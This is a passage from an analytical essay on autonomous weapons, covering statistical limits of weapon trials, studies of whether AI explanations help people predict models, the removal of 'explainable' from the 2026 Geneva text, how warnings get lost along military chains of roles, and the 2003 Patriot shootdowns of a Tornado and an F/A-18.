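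The law gives this view some support, because the forecast it requires can rest entirely on a record of what the weapon has done. If two munitions had the same match rates in every condition a commander might meet, and only one came with an explanation of its behaviour, the explanation probably wouldn't allow him any additional lawful uses.

People already depend on many things that they can't explain. Handlers trust dogs to find explosives without knowing how the dogs tell one smell from another, because the dogs have passed their tests. But a test can leave out something important. For *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer had 18 certified teams search rooms in a church after telling the handlers that drugs or explosives might be hidden there. There were none, yet handlers reported at least one find in 123 of 144 searches. Either the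 dogs were responding to their handlers' expectations or the handlers were reporting alerts that hadn't happened. The finding is contested, but it shows that a certified team can have a serious flaw, and that someone needed a theory about the cause to design the test that exposed it.

Soldiers are opaque too, since no officer can inspect a sentry's brain and the reasons people give for split-second decisions are often reconstructions. But an officer can ask the sentry beforehand what he would do about an ambulance covered in mud, and expect a sensible answer because they both know what an ambulance is. The sentry's mistakes will also mostly be ones that another person could imagine making. This helps the officer think about how the sentry would act in untested cases, but he can't reason the same way about a recogniser that classifies a turtle as a rifle.

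Medicine is probably the best comparison for Wood's side. Alex John London notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Regulators accept drugs because trials show that they work. But battlefields differ from one another much more than patients' bodies do, and enemies deliberately change conditions to make weapons fail. Even doctors are wary of giving a drug to children or pregnant women if the trials excluded them. A commander who followed the same practice would use an unexplained weapon only in the conditions covered by its trials.

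### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose testers send a munition past civilian vehicles 300 times and it never reacts. The true rate of false matches could still be above zero. If that rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting no false match in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

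If 300 trials produce no false matches, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true false-match rate is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95 of every 100 such series of trials would produce at least one false match. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this limit.

The commander can combine this with the traffic. The last column below assumes that the true rate is at the upper bound. It gives the longest search that keeps the chance of any false match to the same 5 per cent on the earlier road, which carries 10 civilian vehicles an hour.

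| Trials without a false match | Upper bound on the false-match rate | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 31 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 51 hours |

An advantage of the tested record is that no one needs to examine how the recogniser works to get these figures, which hold for a neural network just as they do for a spring. A single false match in the 300 trials wouldn't invalidate the record either, since the bound would rise only to about 1.6 per cent.

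The trials have to be independent, though. If the 300 trials were 30 passes over each of 10 lorries, and each lorry gives the same result every time, the testers have only 10 separate results, and the bound is 26 per cent. If only 30 of the 300 trials took place at dusk, those trials alone give a bound of 9.5 per cent for dusk. If none took place in fog, the trials provide no evidence about how the weapon performs in fog.

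The number of trials needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Five kinds of civilian vehicle, four kinds of weather, three heights and four backgrounds make 240 combinations, and 300 trials of each would come to 72,000. Testers of a heat sensor could argue that some of these differences don't matter, because they know what affects heat. They can't safely leave out any of them when testing a trained recogniser, and there may be other backgrounds they haven't thought to include.

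Simulation is the obvious way to run that many trials, and the Geneva drafts referred to it. Stop Killer Robots cautioned in March 2026 about testing based on "realistic simulations". A simulated lorry may lack whatever feature of a real lorry raises the score, and if nobody knows what that feature is, nobody can check that the simulation includes it. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security also objected that the draft no longer called for testing in "variable" environments, which would allow testing in a few settings unlike those of actual use.

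The bound also assumes that the weapon will encounter roughly the same mix of objects in the field as in the trials. Suppose a pattern that triggers a false match appears in only one of 100,000 natural scenes. An enemy who discovers it can paint it on a hundred empty sheds, and the false-match rate from the trials will no longer apply.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Explanations would make up for some of these gaps if they helped people predict what a recogniser will do in untested cases. Researchers can check this by showing people a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and asking them to predict further decisions or spot mistakes. None of the following experiments involved weapons, and most participants were students or paid volunteers.

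Two experiments from 2025 suggest that explanations can easily raise confidence more than they should. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a language model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, so it seems users may gain more from an honest statement of uncertainty than from additional reasons.

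*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, describes an experiment in which about 300 people judged loan applications with the help of an AI adviser. Some saw explanations on a dashboard, and others could ask for them in a chat. Those with the chat understood the system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the adviser too much, including when it was wrong, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the system better than they did.

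For weapons with cameras, older experiments on image recognition are more relevant. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues had 1,150 people study a recogniser's decisions and then predict its decisions on new pictures. While studying, some groups also saw heat maps that marked the important parts of each picture. The maps helped when the recogniser used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and when it sorted leaves by details that an untrained person would miss. They didn't help people predict the errors of a recogniser trained on a large, varied collection of everyday objects, which is the task most like the commander's.

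Another problem is that people often find explanations for wrong decisions convincing. In *HIVE* (2022), a study by Kim, Meister and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants, people judged whether a recogniser's decision was right after seeing an explanation for it. When the decision was wrong, they found about 60 per cent of the explanations convincing. An operator who has to confirm targets would be in much the same position. If the screen highlights part of a bus and labels it a turret, he may well start to see a turret.

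Being able to follow a model completely may not make people better at catching its mistakes. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, on a model that estimated the prices of New York flats. Participants who could see the whole formula predicted the model's estimates better than those who couldn't, if the formula was short. But they were worse at noticing when the model made a large error on an unusual flat, apparently because the screen showed too much information.

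The clearest success for explanations comes from a small experiment. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad recogniser that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. They showed its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible basis for its decisions. After the students saw which parts of the pictures it had used, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

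The results are easier to reconcile if explanations are better at exposing one crude flaw than at conveying everything a recogniser does. If so, Wood is roughly right about users. A commander who has a few minutes to study a heat map probably won't foresee more than he would from a good table of match rates, and he may become overconfident. But explanations can be very valuable to testers. If a heat map suggests that a munition reacts to churned-up ground, they can check by driving lorries across a ploughed field. If the test confirms it, the manual should say that the munition may attack any vehicle on churned-up ground. That warning is part of functional understanding, and a commander who knows nothing about the model's weights can apply it to a tractor, even if nobody tested the munition on tractors.

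For some recognisers, nobody will find a sentence like that. The weapon might still be usable over open sea or in a closed military zone, where trials can cover nearly everything it could meet. Trials can't do that for a road through a town, so the commander would have neither a rule nor a relevant record to rely on. The ICRC's conclusion seems correct for that use, but the reason is that the commander can't predict the weapon's behaviour, not that he can't explain it.

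### How "explainable" dropped out of the Geneva text

Diplomats in Geneva argued over the same distinction in September 2026. Their starting draft report had a subparagraph on how autonomous weapons function, which according to the ICRC required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC wanted states to keep the subparagraph as one of the text's safeguards against indiscriminate attacks. Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without all four.

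On 2 September, several states asked how predictable a weapon would have to be. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. It took "traceable" to mean that people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output. Because the draft already covered predictability elsewhere in the subparagraph, the United Kingdom suggested a sentence requiring only that the system's behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use.

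But the revised draft that the chair circulated the next morning dropped "explainable" and kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard these as agreed terms in humanitarian law or as having a shared interpretation, and said he had tried to clarify what they meant in this context.

That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru all regretted that "explainable" was removed, while other states objected to the remaining wording. The United States said it had a fundamental concern with some of the terminology and would prefer to delete the subparagraph, but was willing to work on the concepts if the text tied them more closely to compliance with humanitarian law. Israel also supported deletion, objecting especially to "traceable", and said it was unclear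 what standards the terms set or how they related to the law.

Türkiye objected more specifically that absolute predictability isn't a realistic standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system or for a human operator. It therefore wanted a qualifier on "predictable" as well as on "reliable". Türkiye was right that no number of trials can bring the upper bound down to zero. But Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability and was open to a qualifier, so their positions were close. None of the objectors really answered Switzerland's question of how a state could comply with humanitarian law, for instance in assessing collateral damage, if it couldn't predict the effects of its own weapons.

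The disagreement over "explainable" may have been partly about what the word meant. A speaker for Nottingham University defined explainability as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions. Stop Killer Robots called it essential for people to "sufficiently functionally" understand these systems. Both are close to functional understanding, and neither requires anyone to explain a model's individual weights. A state that took the word to mean a full technical reason for every output would have had good reason to object, since developers often can't give one.

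The adopted report contains none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records their removal and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text in general, but does not attribute this cut to them. The only remaining requirement on this point is that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood".

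Two days earlier, Utrecht University had suggested that the subparagraph could be removed without losing its substance. In its view, the ban on using weapons whose effects users can't anticipate already required predictability, and the provision on understanding covered much of explainability. It considered traceability the least protected of the four and proposed that states keep operational logs so they could review how a weapon had functioned. Pakistan also did not see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. Without logs, investigators may have to rely on finding an unencrypted computer, like the one in the Molniya drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

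## Who in a military must know what, and how the knowledge reaches them

A commander has to know what an autonomous weapon is likely to strike before using it, while investigators can work out afterwards why it struck what it did if they have a good log. Most of the facts the commander needs start out with other people. Engineers understand the sensor, testers have measured how often it matches objects to targets, and intelligence officers know who uses the roads in the area. In a large military these people may work in different countries and never meet, so the commander's understanding depends on what each of them passes on.

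### Seven roles

A legal reviewer assesses the weapon itself, while a legal adviser gives the commander an opinion on a particular attack. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to carry out legal reviews and to have legal advisers available.

| Role | Needs to know | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the sensor and software produce a match, and what the training images left out | Known weaknesses, the conditions the design assumes, and every later change |
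| Tester | Enough about the design to guess what else might match, and where users will take the weapon | Match rates for each kind of object and condition, and a list of what nobody tested |
| Legal reviewer | What the weapon does in its normal or expected uses, and how good the evidence is | Whether the state may use it, on what conditions, and why |
| Legal adviser | The law on this attack, the reviewer's conditions and the planner's forecast | An opinion, and the facts it depends on |
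| Planner | Match rates, the limits a user can set, the traffic and the enemy's activity | The options, with the false matches to expect from each |
| Commander | What the weapon is likely to strike here and now, how sure the staff are, and what would change the forecast | Limits on time, area and strikes, and when to stop |
| Operator | What normal and abnormal behaviour look like, how to stop the weapon and how long that takes | What the weapon did, including false matches |

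Only the designer and the tester need much technical understanding, and the tester needs it mainly to choose which objects to test the weapon on. The others can work from a description of what the weapon does, as long as it is complete. The planner is the first person who has to combine facts about the weapon with facts about the place, because a useful forecast requires both match rates and traffic counts.

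In a small drone unit, one lieutenant may be the planner, commander and operator, with a legal adviser available only by radio. Fewer facts get lost as people pass them on, but the lieutenant has to know what would otherwise be divided among three people.

### How a warning about lorries becomes "low risk"

The munition in the earlier examples matched 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, because it matched lorries half the time and never matched cars. Suppose the testers got that figure from 900 passes over cars, with no matches, and 100 passes over lorries, with 50 matches, and also recorded whether each lorry was warm. Lorries that had just been driven produced a match in 45 of 50 passes, and lorries that had stood overnight did so in 5 of 50. A commander would want to know that the munition would attack about nine in ten of the lorries it met on the move.

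All of this is in the test report. The legal reviewer reads the report and approves the munition on condition that users "take account of civilian heavy vehicles". The manual's writers work from the approval and the report's summary, so they copy the condition and give the civilian match rate as 5 per cent. An instructor with an hour for the subject tells the class that the munition ignores 95 per cent of civilian vehicles. An officer who took the course tells the commander that the risk of false matches is low. When the munition later finds a lorry, the operator's screen shows a box labelled "armoured vehicle, 0.93".

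Nobody has lied, and most of these statements are accurate but incomplete. Suppose the commander launches at night, when the road still carries 10 civilian vehicles an hour, all of them lorries. Using the manual's 5 per cent, he would expect a 22 per cent chance of at least one false match in half an hour. But 10 moving lorries an hour produce 9 false matches an hour on average, so the actual chance is about 99 per cent.

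The fact passes through four handovers between the test report and the commander's briefing: to the reviewer, the manual, the course and the briefing officer. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover preserves it 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The fact would then reach the commander 0.9^4, or 66 per cent, of the time. A card that the testers wrote and packed with the weapon might need only two handovers and arrive 81 per cent of the time. With both routes in use, the commander would miss the fact only about 7 per cent of the time. Real failures aren't independent, since neither route helps if the testers never tried a lorry, but a second, shorter route still seems well worth the cost of printing a card.

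The card would also help because a sentence is harder to reduce to a single average than a table is. An instructor can easily repeat "Attacks about nine in ten lorries that have recently been driving", and a briefing officer can easily remember it. The military could let people who pass on such a sentence add to it but forbid them to shorten it.

### Narrow tests, secrets and people who leave

If the testers had used only lorries that had stood overnight, they would have reported a match rate of 10 per cent, and everyone after them could have passed it on accurately. Mistakes this early are hard to correct because later staff have no particular reason to doubt the number.

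Recent American policy makes it easier for parts of the military to share test results. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on weapons against drones that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026. If one part of the defence department has already cleared a system, others must use its documentation to speed up their own approvals. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This should bring good test results to units that would never have seen them, but it will also spread results from tests that covered a narrow range of conditions. For example, "defending an airfield" might count as the same use in a desert and beside a town, even if the system was tested only in the desert.

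The memorandum also sets a target of 10 days for legal reviews, counted from when the reviewers have the information they need, and lets operators use some systems before the longer-term documentation is finished. Reviewers in a hurry will probably rely more on summaries. But the memorandum rightly counts delivery of a system as a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

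Secrecy is harder to criticise than haste, because an enemy who knew what the munition mistakes for targets could use those things as cheap decoys. It could, for example, park warm lorries around an empty field. But a military could tell every user that the munition attacks lorries and still keep the thresholds and exact match rates secret. The enemy might capture the card, but would probably learn much the same from watching a few strikes.

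Outsiders can't tell how well militaries get this knowledge to the people who need it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss how the department had reviewed any particular weapon. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the US doctrine on choosing targets that officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the only version available to the public dates from 2018. Keeping information from the public doesn't show that American commanders lack what they need to know.

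Suppliers have their own reasons to withhold information, since training images and models are valuable and a frank list of weaknesses would help competitors. A buyer can measure match rates without seeing any code if the contract allows it to test the weapon freely and share the results with its units. But it can't easily find out what the supplier has changed since the tests. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) partly addresses this by directing US agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government then has to tell the units that use the system about any changes.

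Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, even if this leaves military personnel less clear about how the products work. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", someone who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator had to approve each engagement. Only doctrine and procedure stop some weapons from selecting targets themselves. The user of such a weapon needs to know which mode it is in and who can change that mode, and may not learn this from the sales description.

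Buyers have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract. In a note on military procurement, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes procurement as the stage at which states specify how people will interact with a system, review its legality and carry out assurance. States could also require the supplier to hand over its own false-match results and give notice of every update.

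The Pentagon now plans to shorten the whole route. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, an initiative to connect robotics companies directly with military units and use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity. A unit that can call the engineer may learn about the lorries sooner than it would from a manual. But the engineer works for the seller, and the military may learn little about false matches from combat unless somebody examines the wrecks, so the project would need to keep independent testers involved.

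A unit loses knowledge as its people leave. If everyone in a unit takes a course, but a third of them are replaced each year and nobody teaches it again, only about 44 per cent of the unit will have taken it after two years. Those who leave may also have noticed things that were never in the manual, such as that the weapon tends to lose targets near fires.

Users also have to report what they see in the field to the testers, because they will meet objects that nobody included in the tests. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The GAO questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know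 whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. The sample is small, and the answers may improve because some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an operator who sees a munition dive on a lorry may have nobody to report it to.

### What official rules ask of users

The most detailed public rules come from the United States. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained in a system's capabilities and in the doctrine and tactics for using it. The services must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that both commanders and operators know the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including the effects of possible enemy action against the system.

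"Functioning" reads more naturally as functional understanding because it appears next to capabilities, limitations and operational conditions, though it could also mean how the system works inside. Elsewhere the directive requires "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding of the technology", which is closer to technical understanding, but it doesn't specify who they are.

An inspector could check part of this by finding out whether a service has certified its operators. But the certificate is for training, and people can complete a course without understanding much. The services must also ensure that commanders understand the weapon, but the directive provides certificates only for operators and doesn't specify how much commanders must understand. It requires anyone who authorises or directs an attack to do so with "appropriate care".

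Before an autonomous weapon enters service, three senior officials usually have to verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and are using that training. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacking equipment are exempt from this check. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the check for other weapons when there is an urgent military need, but the services would still have to train people. The directive doesn't apply to mines.

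The most useful provision may be a less conspicuous one requiring combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field of activity, to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training. If nobody tested the munition around moving lorries, sending it to a road full of them would be hard to reconcile with that duty. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the test report with the attack order, without having to decide what "appropriate" means.

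In a June 2026 White House memorandum, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December. Trump also ordered a curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations for national-security staff. That should help, but an officer who knows that image recognisers often fail in unfamiliar places may still not know that a particular munition attacks lorries.

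Official descriptions of the directive can also mislead. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without an operator. The official added, more accurately, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

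Other governments' rules are shorter and vaguer. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, isn't legally binding. It calls for training so that people who use military AI, or approve its use, "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". Unlike Directive 3000.09's certificate, this clearly covers commanders. The purpose of this understanding is to make appropriate judgements in context and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Stating that purpose makes "sufficiently" a little less vague, because one can ask whether a commander knew enough for the decision he took.

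The United Kingdom adopted "understanding" as one of five principles for military AI in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in the means for this. Under the policy, the right level of understanding depends on the role and the system. It may include knowing where not to use a system, how well it performs and how it fails, which is a good outline of functional understanding. JSP 936, the defence ministry's directive of November 2024, puts the principles into effect and makes named senior officers responsible for them. Because it covers all kinds of defence AI, from office software to weapons, the team in charge of a particular weapon has to set the level of understanding it requires.

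NATO's 2021 principles are even vaguer. They call for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", which describes the software rather than anyone's knowledge of it. The Geneva wording, "can be understood", has the same weakness.

| Rule | Operative words | Who has to understand | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" | Operators and commanders | Operators' certificates, the verification before service, and whether use matches testing |
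| Political Declaration | "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" | Those who use AI or approve its use | Whether they had training |
| UK principles and JSP 936 | "appropriately understood" | "Relevant individuals" | Whether a named officer is responsible |
| NATO principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Nobody in particular | Whether a review took place |

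None of these rules sets a standard of understanding that a particular commander could meet or fail to meet, and there is a reasonable case for leaving it open. The American directive uses a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and according to Just Security the United States said in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level changes with the circumstances. For example, a captain using a missile defence at sea needs to know different things from a lieutenant with a drone near a town.

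But this justifies leaving the required level of understanding open only in a general policy. The people who approve a particular weapon know what it reacts to and could list what its users must know. For the munition in the example, they could require every commander to know that it attacks moving lorries. The general policy would then only need to require such a list for each weapon.

Without lists like these, much depends on staff who can turn general principles into instructions, and the Pentagon is short of them. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) gives more of the GAO's findings. The division for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and by April the department hadn't completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August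 2025, and still had no charter setting out its duties. At a hearing in May 2025, Republican congressman Don Bacon said the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

### Whether the organisation can understand on the commander's behalf

If the testers know about the lorries and the intelligence staff know about the road, the military as a whole may seem to understand the weapon well enough, whatever the commander knows. Organisations routinely manage things that no member fully understands. Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on an American warship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) and found that no sailor calculated the ship's position alone. Some took bearings, and others recorded or plotted them.

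In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two military professors of law at the US Naval War College, come close to this view. They accept that the user of a sophisticated system may know what task it should perform but not how it will perform it. They compare this to a Marine commander who gives her platoon a goal and lets it work out the details within her orders and the law. They think the law and American procedures for reviewing, testing and using weapons together give people sufficient command over autonomous weapons.

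The Dutch legal researcher Merel Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, gives the best account of how this works in practice. She attended targeting courses, wargames and exercises, and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. In NATO operations, she explains, the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets before the military process begins. The commander of the joint force turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks. The staff then analyse, check and prioritise possible targets, and specialists choose a suitable weapon for each. By one estimate she cites, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. Most of the human control over an attack therefore lies with people other than the one who releases the weapon.

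Ekelhof's argument is about control, but it also applies to understanding. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates from a target folder may know little about the building there, and this can be acceptable because other people have studied it for days.

An autonomous weapon fits this model less well. The staff can't compile a folder on the particular vehicle it will strike, because nobody yet knows which one that will be. They can study only the type of target and the area. Much more therefore depends on the step at which specialists match weapons to targets. If nobody raises the fact about the lorries then, it may never be raised. Ekelhof also quotes a warning from US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily routine can lose sight of the commander's objectives, until the work becomes "blind target servicing". She thinks autonomous technologies could strengthen or weaken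 human control, depending on how militaries introduce them.

In the lorry example, the organisation has what logicians call distributed knowledge of the danger. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), call a fact distributed knowledge in a group if it follows from everything the members know between them, even when no member knows it. Suppose the tester knows that the munition's target profile matches nine in ten moving lorries. The intelligence officer knows that a steady stream of civilian lorries, and no other civilian traffic, uses the road after ten at night. The commander knows that the launch is at eleven. Together, these facts imply that the munition will very probably find a civilian lorry that fits its profile. But nobody in the group knows of the danger, and the launch goes ahead.

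Knowledge spread among several people can prevent a mistake only after somebody has put it together. The sailors in Hutchins's study did this every few minutes, plotting their bearings on a chart and passing the result to the officers steering the ship. A military that keeps its match rates in one office and its traffic counts in another has no similar way to combine them. If a commander asked the right questions and his staff gave him wrong answers, he may be blameless, but the law may not excuse the state, which had the information and could have used it.

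The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a stricter test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A system is under meaningful human control, they argue, only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons and its actions can be traced to at least one person with the right understanding. That person, who may have helped to design the system or to use it, must meet two requirements:

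- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to know what the weapon does and expect to answer for the attack. In the lorry example, the tester knows what the munition does to lorries but has never heard of this attack and doesn't expect to answer for it. The commander knows he will answer for the attack but doesn't know about the lorries. Their combined knowledge doesn't satisfy the condition, which seems right, because neither of them has both the knowledge and the reason to stop the launch.

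The condition is too weak a test for a particular attack, though. A designer who understands the munition thoroughly and accepts responsibility for it could meet the condition, but can't know what will be on a particular road on the night of an attack. A commander who has the manual but hasn't read it may also count as "in a position to understand" the weapon. The decision to launch should require that someone who can still refuse actually understands what the weapon is likely to do at that place and time, and knows that they will be held responsible for it. That person should normally be the commander, because the law assigns the decision to the commander.

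A commander doesn't need to know every fact about a complex operation, and nobody could. A planner could tell him that a half-hour search at eleven at night will almost certainly produce a false match, because the munition attacks moving lorries and only lorries use the road then. By day, if the amount of traffic is the same but only a tenth of it is lorries, the chance falls to about 36 per cent. The commander doesn't need the test report if he knows this conclusion, the main reasons for it and roughly what would change it. If he knew only the conclusion, he wouldn't realise that a report of extra lorries on the road that morning mattered.

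The conclusion can also go out of date between approval and attack. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. An observer may have seen them scatter, and an engineer may know that the swarm will then search the whole area. The commander can prevent that search only if he asked before launch what the swarm does when a formation breaks up.

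## Cases and experiments in which users misunderstood the system

A commander who knows how autonomous weapons have failed is more likely to ask the right question before an attack. Some of the best-documented failures involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the three people aboard.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. A computer classifies the objects that the radar tracks and displays them to the crew as icons on a screen (MIT Technology Review). *Patriot Wars*, by the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. In Iraq, crews used Patriot mainly to stop ballistic missiles,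 but they could also use it to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

### How a Tornado became an anti-radiation missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The Tornado had just started its descent, at the published speed and height, when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on the Patriot crew's screen, apparently coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. When no reply came, the crew fired, in accordance with their rules of engagement. The missile hit the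 Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and the board called them "very broad". A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria and was wrongly identified as a missile. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but the broad ones were dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying.

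The US Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. According to the British board, this crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal cites a US Central Command report on the "newly trained operators", while the board considered them fully trained. Both could be accurate, since the crew may have completed a course that didn't cover the mistake they made.

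According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about 0.005 per cent of sorties. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so 18 per cent of them destroyed a friendly aircraft. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, a low error rate per sortie meant a high error rate per engagement. Heavy civilian traffic had the same effect on the munition in the earlier examples.

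### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. Hawley recounts that they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In early April, electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the system. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, a newer type called the PAC-3, turns on its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

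Hawley reported in 2007 that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but his later, more detailed account suggests that the aircraft never fitted the target profile and was flying near a place where the system had detected something that didn't exist. Even a complete list of false matches would not have warned the crew about this.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and that the board judged the director with hindsight. Hawley can't say whether the director had never known that readying a launcher would fire it or had forgotten under pressure. A better manual would have helped only if he had never known.

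### What the crews could have done with more knowledge

Both losses had several causes, and users could have prevented only some of them by knowing more.

| What went wrong | What better-informed users could have done |
|---|---|
| The criteria for anti-radiation missiles fitted a descending aircraft | Waited for the flight path to change, or asked for tighter criteria |
| The Tornado's IFF failed, probably without a warning in the cockpit | The aircrew could have done nothing, but the battery could have given less weight to the missing reply |
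| The battery had no codes for the simpler, unencrypted kind of IFF | Very little without the codes |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Very little, beyond being more cautious |
| The return route didn't take account of where the Patriots were | Planners could have moved it |
| Interference produced a false missile track | Questioned the track, if they knew this could happen |
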